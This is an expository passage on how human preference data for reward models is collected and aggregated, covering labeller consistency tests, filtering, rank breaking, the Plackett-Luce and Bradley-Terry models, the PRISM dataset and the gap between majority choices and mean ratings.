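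Many datasets cannot be used to test whether labellers' choices form cycles. HelpSteer2-Preference has only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. Full rankings, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, cannot contain a cycle because the interface forces the responses into one order. Even if labellers' choices pass the test, their ratings could follow a different order.

### Checking choices against the same person's ratings

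In the most direct test, one person rates both responses and chooses between them, and researchers count strict agreement, ties and reversals. *Same Words, Different Judgments* collected the data for such a test. Each participant judged 20 pairs. They rated both responses with a slider that did not show the number, then chose one or declared a tie.

When participants in the text group chose a winner, their ratings of the two outputs differed by 41.7 points on average. When they declared a tie, the ratings differed by only 3.3 points. For audio, the differences were 27.9 and 3.9 points. In Bansal and colleagues' data, by contrast, an answer of "equal" barely predicted whether another group's ratings would be equal. This suggests that ties match ratings much more closely when the same person gives both.

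The size of these gaps does not show how often people chose the response they had rated lower. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, they also chose immediately after rating, which may have raised agreement between ratings and choices. Even when someone did choose the lower-rated response, it would be hard to interpret unless they repeated the comparison, because the choice could be a slip.

### Filtering labels and labellers

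Developers often discard labels that fail tests like these. Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2-Preference by how closely labellers agreed. They measured agreement between choices, scored from −3 to 3, with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of the difference, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1.

Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. The researchers then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those labels were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. They describe this as strong agreement and a sign of reliable data.

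The increase is mostly a product of the filter. Suppose three labellers pick at random from the six options. There are 216 possible combinations, and in 60 of them the labels are no more than two points apart. If researchers keep only those, kappa rises from 0 to 0.83:

| Labels kept | Kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference | Kappa for three random labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.489 | 0 |
| Only close labels | 0.843 | 0.83 |
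| Only close labels that do not average to zero | 0.878 | 0.86 |

Random labels would therefore look almost as reliable as the real ones after filtering. The raw figure of 0.489 is the better measure of how well the labellers agreed, and it shows that their choices were far from random.

Ghafouri and colleagues filtered labellers rather than individual labels. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected for the same number of requests drawn at random from all those the person had rated. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across all themes. They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a high one as a sign of inconsistency.

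This ratio differs from retest agreement because nobody judged the same request twice. It can also make good judgment look inconsistent. Someone who rates a mild description of animal cruelty 20 and a graphic one 90 looks less consistent than someone who rates both 90. Yet the researchers expected people to rate the graphic description higher in their test with pairs of requests.

The half of the labellers with lower ratios rated requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. The abstract wrongly presents this difference as the amount by which filtering shifts the mean. If both halves rated the same number of requests, keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

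To test whether filtering changes majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and called a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering changed the majority label for 18.6 per cent of requests. In an appendix, they count 17 changed labels with only the more consistent half and 11 with only the less consistent half, but they do not explain how these counts lead to 18.6 per cent or report how many labels would change if a random half were kept. Some change is unsurprising, since the more consistent half gave higher ratings, which could move requests near 50 above that threshold. The result shows that filtering affects the labels, but not that it makes them more accurate.

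### Do filters remove difficult cases and minority views?

Critics can object that filters make data look cleaner by removing legitimate disagreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labels of −3, 2, 2 and 3 would become 2, 2 and 3. The pair would then count as a clear win for response 2, and the data would no longer show that one labeller thought response 1 was much better. Dropping pairs with an average of zero removes those on which labellers were split over which response was slightly better, which made up 22 per cent of the data. This leaves few close calls for training a reward model.

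Ghafouri and colleagues partly answer the concern about minorities. Among the 97 people in their statistical model, age, sex, politics, income and other traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so their filter is unlikely to remove one demographic group. It may still remove a point of view, because people who saw less harm had much higher inconsistency scores (a correlation of −0.65). The researchers interpret this as evidence that unstable judgments are biased towards leniency. But lenient people may distinguish more finely between mild and serious requests on the same theme, which would raise their scores without making them unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting labels this way produces a better reward model.

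Retest agreement is less vulnerable to this objection because it compares labellers with their own earlier answers, so someone with an unusual but stable opinion passes. It can still penalise people who happen to get difficult pairs. To distinguish unreliable labellers from difficult pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues propose calculating retest agreement for each pair as well as for each person. If most people contradict themselves on a pair, the pair is probably difficult, and developers could keep it as a near-even split. If one person contradicts themselves on pairs that everyone else answers consistently, that person is more likely to be the problem.

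### Paying for consistency

Companies can also use these tests to set pay. Liu and colleagues analyse a company that cannot see how carefully a labeller works and a labeller who finds careful work burdensome. The company bases pay on a test such as retest agreement, and can offer either a fixed bonus for passing a threshold or pay that rises steadily with the score.

The researchers compare each scheme with an ideal one in which the company observes the labeller's care directly. With n tested items, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay and 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus. Going from 100 to 400 tested items would cut the loss to about a quarter under rising pay, but only to about 44 per cent under a bonus. They prove that no other contract can make the loss shrink faster than steadily rising pay does.

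These results assume a labeller who either judges carefully or flips a coin. Real labellers can appear consistent in other ways. Someone who always picks the longer response, for example, would give the same answer whenever a pair is repeated or its order is swapped, with little reading. Companies that pay for consistency would therefore also need checks that catch such shortcuts, for example pairs in which the longer response is plainly wrong.

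### A test that compares the two tasks fairly

Researchers could test whether choosing and rating lead to different judgments by having the same people do both tasks twice. For example, 50 labellers could each judge 40 pairs in four sessions at least three days apart, choosing in two sessions and rating in the other two. In the rating sessions, they would see one response at a time, with the two responses from a pair far apart. In the choosing sessions, the positions of the two responses would vary at random.

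Two choosing and two rating sessions can come in six orders. If researchers use each order equally often, the average time between two sessions is the same whether the task changes or not. Opinions that drift over time would then affect same-task and different-task comparisons equally. The workload is realistic. Participants in the text group of *Same Words, Different Judgments* took 79 seconds per pair to give two ratings and a choice, and at that pace 40 pairs take about 53 minutes. Their ratings stayed stable over 20 pairs even as they worked faster.

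For each labeller and pair, researchers would code a session's answer as 1 if it favours response A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it is a tie. They would then multiply the codes from two sessions and average the products over all labellers and pairs. This gives an average for the two choosing sessions (M_CC), one for the two rating sessions (M_RR) and one for choices against ratings (M_CR). Without ties, each average is twice the rate of agreement minus 1. The measure of interest is

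ρ = M_CR / √(M_CC × M_RR)

If both tasks reflect the same latent scores with independent noise, ρ should be close to 1, however unreliable the labellers are. A lower value means the answers differ more between tasks than unreliability within each task explains. Suppose labellers repeat 68 per cent of their choices and 72 per cent of their rating orders. M_CC is then 0.36, M_RR is 0.44, and choices should match ratings about 70 per cent of the time. If they matched 69 per cent of the time, ρ would be 0.95, and there would be little reason to think the tasks differ. If they matched only 60 per cent of the time, ρ would be 0.50, which would be strong evidence of a difference between the tasks.

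With 2,000 combinations of labeller and response pair, each retest rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are related. A rating scale from 1 to 100 would keep ties rare, so ρ would not be lower just because the scale was coarse. If half the labellers rated the responses side by side, researchers could also separate the effect of choosing from the effect of seeing both responses together.

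### Why results for AI judges do not settle the question

AI models that judge responses can be less stable when they choose between responses than when they score them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi and colleagues tested AI judges on responses with distracting features unrelated to quality. The judges' choices flipped in about 35 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for their scores.

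The flips in that experiment followed changes to the responses, so they measure how easily a judge is misled, not how often it contradicts itself on the same item. People may also be distracted by different features than AI judges are. Wang and colleagues cite position bias of 25 to 75 per cent for AI judges such as GPT-4 and Claude, while their own labellers favoured the second response by only 5.1 percentage points. These figures use different measures, but they suggest that a response's position can sway a model far more than a person. Experts who both rated and compared Chinese paintings agreed with one another more closely when choosing between them. Testing whether distracting features sway people's choices more than their ratings would require an experiment that adds those features to responses and has people judge them in both formats.

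## Turning choices and ratings into a preference ordering

Suppose a labeller rates four responses to one prompt, giving A a 6, B and C a 5 each, and D a 2. When shown all four together, the labeller chooses B. Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, so a developer with both labels has to decide whether to record B as preferred to A, following the choice, or A as preferred to B, following the ratings. The data don't show which label is mistaken, or whether either is.

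### Four rules for four responses

A developer could use only the choice, which gives three pairs, with B beating A, C and D, and no order among those three. Using only the ratings gives five pairs: A beats B, C and D, and B and C each beat D. B and C have the same rating, so they don't form a pair.

The developer could also assume that the chosen response, B, deserves the top rating and order the rest by their ratings. The result is B, A, C, D, which contains six pairs. Or the developer could combine the choice and the ratings and discard only the pair on which they conflict, which leaves five pairs.

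| Labels used | A against B | Other pairs | Total | Assumption about the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | B wins | B over C and D | 3 | The choice is right, and the ratings add nothing reliable |
| Ratings only | A wins | A over C and D; B over D; C over D | 5 | The ratings are right, and the choice was a slip |
| Choice first, then ratings | B wins | B over C and D; A over C and D; C over D | 6 | The choice is right about the best response, and the ratings are right about the others |
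| Both, minus the conflict | Dropped | B over C and D; A over C and D; C over D | 5 | Both labels are right wherever they do not conflict |

Putting the choice first yields the most pairs, but the pair "A over C" is doubtful because the developer is trusting the ratings to order A and C after deciding that they were wrong about A and B. If B really is better than A, then either B's rating is too low or A's is too high. If B deserved a 7, the order B, A, C, D is correct. If A deserved only a 4, C should rank above A, and the pair "A over C" is false.

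Discarding cases where the choice and the rating conflict exaggerates how reliably labellers favour the better response. In the baseline with a single latent score, a labeller chooses the better of two responses 73 per cent of the time at a latent gap of 1, and rates it higher 76 per cent of the time. If the developer keeps only the cases where the two labels agree, the better response wins 90 per cent of them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90 per cent win rate implies a gap of about 2.2.

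### Counting the pairs

One choice among K responses gives K − 1 pairs, and a full ranking gives K(K − 1)/2. Some labellers rank only their favourites. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the count when someone ranks the best m responses and leaves the rest unordered:

m(2K − m − 1)/2

With nine responses, naming the best gives 8 pairs, naming the best two in order gives 15, and ranking all nine gives 36.

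Ties reduce these numbers. Each group of t responses with the same rating removes t(t − 1)/2 pairs, so the tie between B and C removes one pair, and a four-way tie would remove all six. Coarse scales make some ties unavoidable. Nine responses rated from 1 to 7 can give at most 34 of the 36 possible pairs, because at least two pairs must be tied.

### The likelihood of a choice and of a ranking

*Rank breaking* is the statistical term for splitting a larger judgment into pairs. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which a choice among three options becomes two pairs, the winner with each of the others. The estimator treats these pairs as independent comparisons.

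The *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets, makes splitting unnecessary. For a single choice, it is the noisy choice formula with β set to 1:

P(B chosen) = exp(r_B) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C) + exp(r_D)]

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe a ranking under this model as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of the four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The probability of the order B, A, C, D is therefore P(B chosen) multiplied by

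exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_C) + exp(r_D)]

and by

exp(r_C) / [exp(r_C) + exp(r_D)]

If the latent scores are 2 for A, 1.5 for B and C, and 0 for D, the labeller chooses B about 26 per cent of the time and ranks the outputs B, A, C, D about 12 per cent of the time.

The 26 per cent is the combined probability of all six rankings that start with B, and the choice does not distinguish between them.

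A full ranking shows the order of the outputs but not how far apart their scores are. Widening every gap between the scores makes the observed ranking more probable, so developers can estimate the gaps only from many judgments that sometimes conflict. As with pairs, neither label determines where zero lies on the scale, so Khetan and Oh require the scores to add up to zero.

### When splitting into pairs distorts the scores

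Splitting a choice into pairwise comparisons gives a different likelihood from the Plackett-Luce formula. With the scores above, B beats A, C and D with probabilities of 0.378, 0.5 and 0.818. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 15 per cent probability of choosing B, compared with 26 per cent under Plackett-Luce. The estimated scores can still be accurate when many labellers have judged the responses, but this depends on which pairs the developer extracts.

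Suppose that, in direct comparisons, labellers are four times as likely to pick X as Y, four times as likely to pick X as Z, and equally likely to pick Y or Z. If each labeller instead names the best of the three, they name X 4 times out of 6 and Y 1 time out of 6. The pairs extracted from these choices favour X over Y by four to one, which matches the direct comparison.

If each labeller names only the worst output, they name X in 1 case out of 15, Y in 7 and Z in 7. The pair "X over Y" appears whenever Y is worst, and "Y over X" whenever X is worst, so the pairs now favour X by seven to one. More data would not correct the error.

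Ratings with ties can create the same problem. In the four-response example, A has the top rating, D has the lowest, and B and C are equal. Once A is set aside, the ratings show only which of B, C and D is worst. According to Khetan and Oh, who build on a proof by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, a response can be counted as the winner of pairs without biasing the scores only if the data place every other response either above or below it. A meets this condition, so its three wins can be used, but B and C are tied, so using their wins over D would bias the scores.

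The proof covers cases where someone decides in advance which positions the labeller will reveal. With ratings, the labeller's own answers determine where the ties fall, so the size and direction of the bias may differ. Still, the pairs that remain after dropping ties are not equivalent to pairs that labellers compared directly.

### Ratings recorded as choices

In some datasets, a conflict like the one between A and B cannot appear, because the labellers only rated responses and never chose between them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then talked to chatbots. Each opening prompt went to up to four of 21 language models. Participants rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The model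 with the highest rating continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two more responses from that model.

PRISM has a field that marks responses as chosen. According to the codebook, the chosen response is the one with the highest rating, with ties broken at random. Given the ratings in the example, the field would mark A as chosen and would not show that the labeller preferred B. The field also marks 27,437 responses as chosen across 27,172 turns, so some turns must have more than one chosen response, contrary to the codebook.

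The study's wording makes it easy to mistake these labels for real choices. After each conversation, participants judged statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written", although they had only rated the responses with sliders. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a later reanalysis of PRISM, also treats the top-rated opening response as the chosen one.

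Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings partly because researchers can convert ratings to rankings but not rankings to ratings. Any set of ratings without ties produces a ranking, but it may not be the ranking the person would have given. A follow-up study makes it possible to check whether the two match.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from a study two years earlier. In each trial, a participant talked to four models side by side, then ranked the four conversations and rated each from 0 to 100. The researchers converted the ratings into a ranking and compared it with the participant's own. The same model came first in both rankings in 68.8 per cent of trials, against 25 per cent expected by chance. In roughly three trials out of ten, labelling the highest-rated model "chosen" would have selected a different model from the one the participant ranked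 first.

The average Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.57. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so without ties about 78 per cent of pairs would agree. Many comparisons were probably close, because participants judged whole conversations and two of the four models were almost equally popular. The mismatch may be smaller for responses that differ more.

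Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared people's ratings of single responses with their choices between pairs. Two graduate students judged each of 720 pairs from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. They rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose between the two or answered "None". The researchers converted each student's two ratings for a pair into A, B or "None" and compared the result with that student's choice.

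The labels matched in 60 per cent of cases. In another 28 per cent, one label favoured a response and the other was "None". The remaining 12 per cent were reversals, in which students chose the response they had rated lower. Students answered "None" in 20 per cent of their choices, so reversals made up about 15 per cent of the cases in which they picked a response.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that choosing and rating may measure different things. Individual students' choices conflicted with their own ratings in 12 per cent of cases, but two students choosing between the same responses disagreed more often, in 19 per cent. Without repeated choices from the same student, we cannot tell how many of the conflicts between choices and ratings were ordinary changes of mind.

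### Pairs that nobody compared

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on preferences derived entirely from ratings. Their system writes statements that people with different political views might all accept. Participants gave their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, then read six candidate statements one at a time and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

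The researchers turned each participant's six ratings into 15 pairs and dropped the ties. For example, someone who gave ratings of 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 3 would contribute 11 pairs. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers removed participants whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent. They then trained the reward model to predict which of two statements a person with a given opinion would prefer.

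Converting ratings to pairs discards each person's overall level of agreement and the size of the gaps between their ratings. Yet when the researchers combined the reward model's scores to find the best statement for a group, they assumed that the scores were comparable between people.

If the group's score is an average, losing each person's overall level doesn't matter, because adding a constant to one person's scores doesn't change the order of the statements. It can matter if the aim is to please the least satisfied member, because the constant may determine who that is.

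Other developers ask labellers for the ranking directly, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. If a labeller ranked the four example responses B, A, C, D, this would give the same six pairs as putting the choice first and ordering the rest by rating, but it would be better evidence because the labeller would have placed A above C while looking at both.

The recipe in Lambert's textbook, by contrast, keeps only one pair per prompt. Here it would pair A with a random draw from B, C and D, so one time in three the only pair that enters the training data contradicts the labeller's choice.

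| Source | What people provided | What the developer records | Ties | A against B in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses | All pairs | Dropped | Follows the labeller's ranking |
| Bakker and colleagues | Six ratings from 1 to 7 | All pairs, at most 15 | Dropped | A wins |
| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | Up to four ratings from 1 to 100 | One response marked as chosen | Random pick | A wins |
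| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two ratings from 1 to 5 | A, B or "None" | Kept as "None" | A wins |
| Lambert's textbook | Ratings of several responses | The top response against a random lower-rated one | Never paired with the top response | A wins if the draw picks B |

The pairing rule also determines how many pairs a study produces. PRISM has 40,934 responses not marked as chosen, so pairing each with the chosen response from its turn gives about 41,000 pairs. Using every pair within a turn would give up to 67,000 before excluding ties, because the four responses in an opening turn form six pairs, only three of which include the chosen response.

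### Ties and near-ties

Breaking a tie at random records a preference that nobody expressed. In the example, breaking the tie between B and C this way would record "C over B" half the time, although the labeller chose B. Coarse rating scales make ties common. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 41 per cent of the human-labelled pairs had equal ratings, so this method would have labelled those pairs by chance. Where labellers had a slight preference, half of these labels would have been wrong.

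Dropping ties avoids false preferences but discards evidence that two responses are about equally good. Counting a tie as half a win for each response keeps that evidence, because the Bradley-Terry model fits such a pair best when the two scores are equal. If a labeller has both rated and chosen, as in the example, the choice can break the tie. "B over C" is then a real preference, provided the labeller was not forced to guess.

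Exact ties are less common on a 100-point slider, but small gaps may not reflect a real preference. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which one participant had rated identical responses, usually because two related models had answered a prompt in the same words. The two ratings differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. They recommend treating gaps below a threshold of 5 to 10 points as ties.

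Most of these participants could see the identical responses at the same time, so the differences show how precisely people can position a slider, not how much their opinion varies between readings. A threshold of 5 to 10 points removes the slider error but leaves much of the variation in opinion.

Thresholds can also produce results that fit no ranking. Suppose three responses have ratings of 60, 64 and 68, and a win requires a gap of more than 5 points. The second ties with both the first and the third, but the third beats the first. A developer who needs a ranking would have to break at least one of those ties arbitrarily.

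The threshold chosen has limited effects on broad comparisons. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models from participants' ratings, they counted each tie as one win for each model. Changing the threshold hardly affected the top and bottom of the ranking, though models in the middle moved. Ratings also tended to be far apart in a conversation's first turn, where Chen and colleagues report a median gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest. The threshold matters more in later turns, because both responses come from one model and their ratings differ less.

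### Many pairs from one judgment

Ranking four responses produces six pairs, but these contain less information than six separate comparisons. Six separate comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these match a possible ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle. One mistake in a ranking can also affect several pairs. If a labeller misreads the worst of nine responses and ranks it first, eight of the 36 pairs will be wrong.

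*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) notes that the pairs are dependent even when labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. For full rankings, this dependence does not by itself distort the scores. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains that the model is internally consistent, so the probability of ranking A above C does not depend on whether the labeller also ranked B and D. Each pair taken alone therefore follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

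*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reports that splitting complete rankings into pairs performs about as well as using the full likelihood, but that doing the same with partial rankings can give wrong scores. So developers who want to use all the pairs have good reason to collect complete rankings, as long as labellers can produce them carefully.

Because the pairs are dependent, a margin of error that treats 36 of them as independent judgments will be too narrow. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which develops tests of whether two groups have different preferences, solves this by using each item in only one pair. The four example responses would then give two pairs, such as A against B and C against D, and nine responses would give four. These pairs are independent under the Plackett-Luce model, but most possible comparisons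 go unused.

Long rankings can also dominate a dataset. If every pair counts equally, a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) has six times the influence of a prompt with four (6 pairs). *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* gives each pair a weight of 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of responses to the prompt. The two prompts then have total weights of 4.5 and 2, so influence is proportional to the number of responses.

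Developers who test a reward model on held-out pairs need to put all pairs from one ranking in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the training data could include "B over A" and "A over C" while the test data include "B over C", which follows from the other two. A model could get that test pair right using the scores it learned for B and C in training, so its test accuracy would overstate its accuracy on new responses.

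## When the majority's choice is not the top-rated response on average

When several people label the same responses, the one most of them choose can have the lower average rating, even if every labeller chooses the response they rate higher. Here three labellers rate two responses from 1 to 5:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Labeller 2 | 5 | 4 | A |
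| Labeller 3 | 1 | 5 | B |
| Combined | Mean 3.67 | Mean 4.33 | A, by two to one |

Strict agreement holds for all three labellers, so neither random error nor a change of opinion explains the result. A is the majority's choice because two of the three prefer it. The mean also depends on the size of each difference, and B's is higher because labeller 3 favours B by 4 points, while labellers 1 and 2 favour A by a combined 2.

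### Whether one person's points equal another's

The mean makes sense only if a point from labeller 3 is worth as much as a point from the others. Differences in leniency don't affect the comparison, because each person rated both responses, but labeller 3 may use more of the scale. If their gap of 4 points reflects the same strength of preference as the others' gaps of 1, the true balance of preference is two to one for A.

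Developers could rescale each labeller's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With only two responses, A would get 1, 1 and 0, and B would get 0, 0 and 1. The means would be 0.67 and 0.33, which are the shares of the vote. With more responses per person, rescaling keeps some information about how strongly people prefer one response to another, but it treats everyone's favourite as equally good for them and everyone's least favourite as equally bad.

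*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) makes this problem central to its criticism of averaged ratings. It draws on Craig Boutilier's 2003 proof that averaging is sound if people agree on which outcomes are best and worst and on the number given to each. Researchers can approximate this in translation by showing everyone a correct and an incorrect version. They cannot do so for stories, because excellent stories differ too much for one to be everyone's maximum.

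Average ratings can rank systems wrongly even with a single labeller, because of rounding. Suppose a labeller rounds every score up to a whole number. A system whose stories are all worth 2.1 then gets an average rating of 3. A system whose stories are worth 2 half the time and 2.6 the other half is better on average, at 2.3, but gets an average rating of only 2.5.

As an alternative, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ask people to read several outputs from two systems and estimate the chance that one is the better writer. They tested this with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The researchers expected each larger version to beat the next smaller one, and people to beat the smallest version and tie with the largest. The probability estimates matched all five expectations, and ratings from 1 to 5 matched two.

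The ratings matched expectations better than that count suggests. People rated the expected side higher in all four comparisons that should have had a winner, but two of the differences were not statistically significant. In the fifth comparison, they rated the largest GPT-3 higher than human writers, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The expectations were based on model size and earlier research, so these 90 people may not have shared them.

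Probability estimates are easier to compare between people than ratings, but they do not show how much better one system is. If the three labellers in the example were certain of their preferences, they would put A's chance of being better at 100, 100 and 0 per cent. The average is 67 per cent, so A wins again.

### What a reward model learns from pooled choices

A reward model trained on the three labellers' choices would score A higher by ln 2, or 0.69, because two of the three chose it. A reward model trained on their ratings with squared error would learn the mean ratings and score B higher by 0.67. The first would train a language model to favour A and the second would train it to favour B, even though the same three people supplied both sets of labels and each chose the response they rated higher.

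With more than two responses, pooled choices can also differ from the majority's choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study labels that depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that influences the label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model then orders responses by their *Borda count*, which here is essentially the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

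Five labellers who rate three responses from 1 to 7 are enough to show the effect:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from each of three labellers | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Ratings from each of two labellers | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean rating | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Response A has the highest mean rating, and 60 per cent of labellers choose it over each of the others. But the fitted reward model ranks B first and predicts that 58 per cent would choose B over A. B comes out ahead because all five labellers prefer it to C, while only three prefer A to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the majority and the mean can agree on every pair while the reward model contradicts both.

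*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, notes that voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. The survey also repeats Dai and Fleisig's caution about the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write a vast number of responses, and it changes as developers collect data. A response's share of wins therefore depends on which rivals the developer happens to sample, and the reward model would have put A first if C had never appeared.

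Labellers who understood this could gain by lying. If the three who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average share of wins would fall from 70 to 40 per cent and A would come first. When ratings are averaged, labellers can gain by exaggerating. Labellers 1 and 2 in the first example could give B a 1, lowering its mean to 2.33 and putting A ahead. In a plain vote between two responses, no labeller can gain by misreporting their preference.

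Siththaranjan and colleagues show that choices and mean ratings give the same order if individual opinions vary independently around each response's mean, in the same way for every response, and the variation has a reasonably ordinary distribution such as the normal. The five labellers do not meet these conditions because they disagree sharply about A and not at all about B and C. Choices and mean ratings are therefore most likely to give different orders when some responses divide people and others do not.

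Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes a response 1 point less useful to each high-income student and 10 points more useful to each low-income student. If 80 per cent of students have high incomes, mentioning it raises average usefulness by 1.2 points, yet 80 per cent of choices go against it. The researchers do not conclude that averages are always better, because giving full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide how a chatbot behaves.

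### Can inconsistent choices reveal strength?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, developers can estimate the gaps between one person's latent scores from how consistently that person chooses. But most datasets combine many people's choices, which hides each person's gaps.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can lower the average score. They assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with scores from 0 to 1 and a rationality parameter β. For example, a population constructed by their method, with β at 5, could have about 20 per cent of people who give response A a score of 1 and every other response 0. The rest give A a score of 0 and every other response 0.1. When A is compared with another response, members of the minority choose A 99 per cent of the time, and members of the majority choose the other response 62 per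 cent of the time. The pooled choices split evenly in every comparison, which makes all the responses look equally good, although the average score is about 0.20 for A and 0.08 for each of the others.

The minority cannot choose A more than 100 per cent of the time, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference does not change the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that at β = 5, if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 1/2.5 of the best achievable average, however many people take part. The pooled Bradley-Terry model may fall further short of the best average, but by a factor of no more than about 6.4 if developers do not limit how far the language model may move from its original behaviour. If they do, the possible loss grows exponentially with β. A more elaborate method might detect the minority if people each make several comparisons and the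 developer records who made them.

### The same problem across prompts

A single person's choices can also fail to identify the best language model, because a model answers many prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better responses to the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, just as two of the three labellers chose response A, but model A is far more valuable.

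Their proof needs only two prompts:

1. Two models differ only on prompts 1 and 2. The first model has the better response to prompt 1, and the second has the better response to prompt 2.
2. One possible developer cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model. Another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second model.
3. Both developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would make identical choices.
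4. A training method that sees only choices receives the same data in both cases and must select the same model. It therefore selects the wrong one for one of the developers.

Collecting more choices would not help, since the two developers would make the same ones. Whitfill and Slocum treat the goal as satisfying one person, the developer, so their argument also does not depend on disagreement between labellers.

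Human choices are noisy, but how often people choose one response over another may not show how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that people would correct an obvious spelling mistake and a dangerous medical claim with almost equal consistency, though the second matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, so this frequency can't be measured. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add that developers would need to know in advance how noise relates to strength of preference. In one version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing a response is its value divided by the sum of the two values, so a response with a value of 10 beats one with a value of 5 exactly as often as 0.2 beats 0.1.

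Ordinary ratings would solve only part of the problem. On a 1-to-7 scale, the largest possible gap between two ratings is six times the smallest, so a critical correction could never count for more than six stylistic ones. A rating also measures the quality of the response, not the importance of the prompt, so an excellent poem and an excellent answer about drug doses could both deserve a 7.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

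Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. They prove that a reward model fitted to these amounts leads to the best available model if the data cover every pair of responses and the amounts measure value correctly.

Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from two existing datasets. They reported spending 6 to 10 per cent longer on each item when they stated an amount than when they only chose a response. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation to make them comparable. One of the higher amounts, 6.34, was for replacing the meaningless output "#NAME?" with a list of common data structures. Making a correct answer about the term "nuclear family" more formal and detailed was worth 0.13.

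The researchers then trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and with their own variant of DPO, which learns from the stated amounts. On pairs kept out of training, the variant predicted the amounts with a mean squared error 55.92 per cent lower than DPO's, so the amounts contain a pattern that a model can learn. But squared error also penalises predictions that are on the wrong scale, and only the variant was trained to predict amounts. Part of the reduction in error may therefore come from better-scaled predictions rather than better knowledge of which improvements matter.

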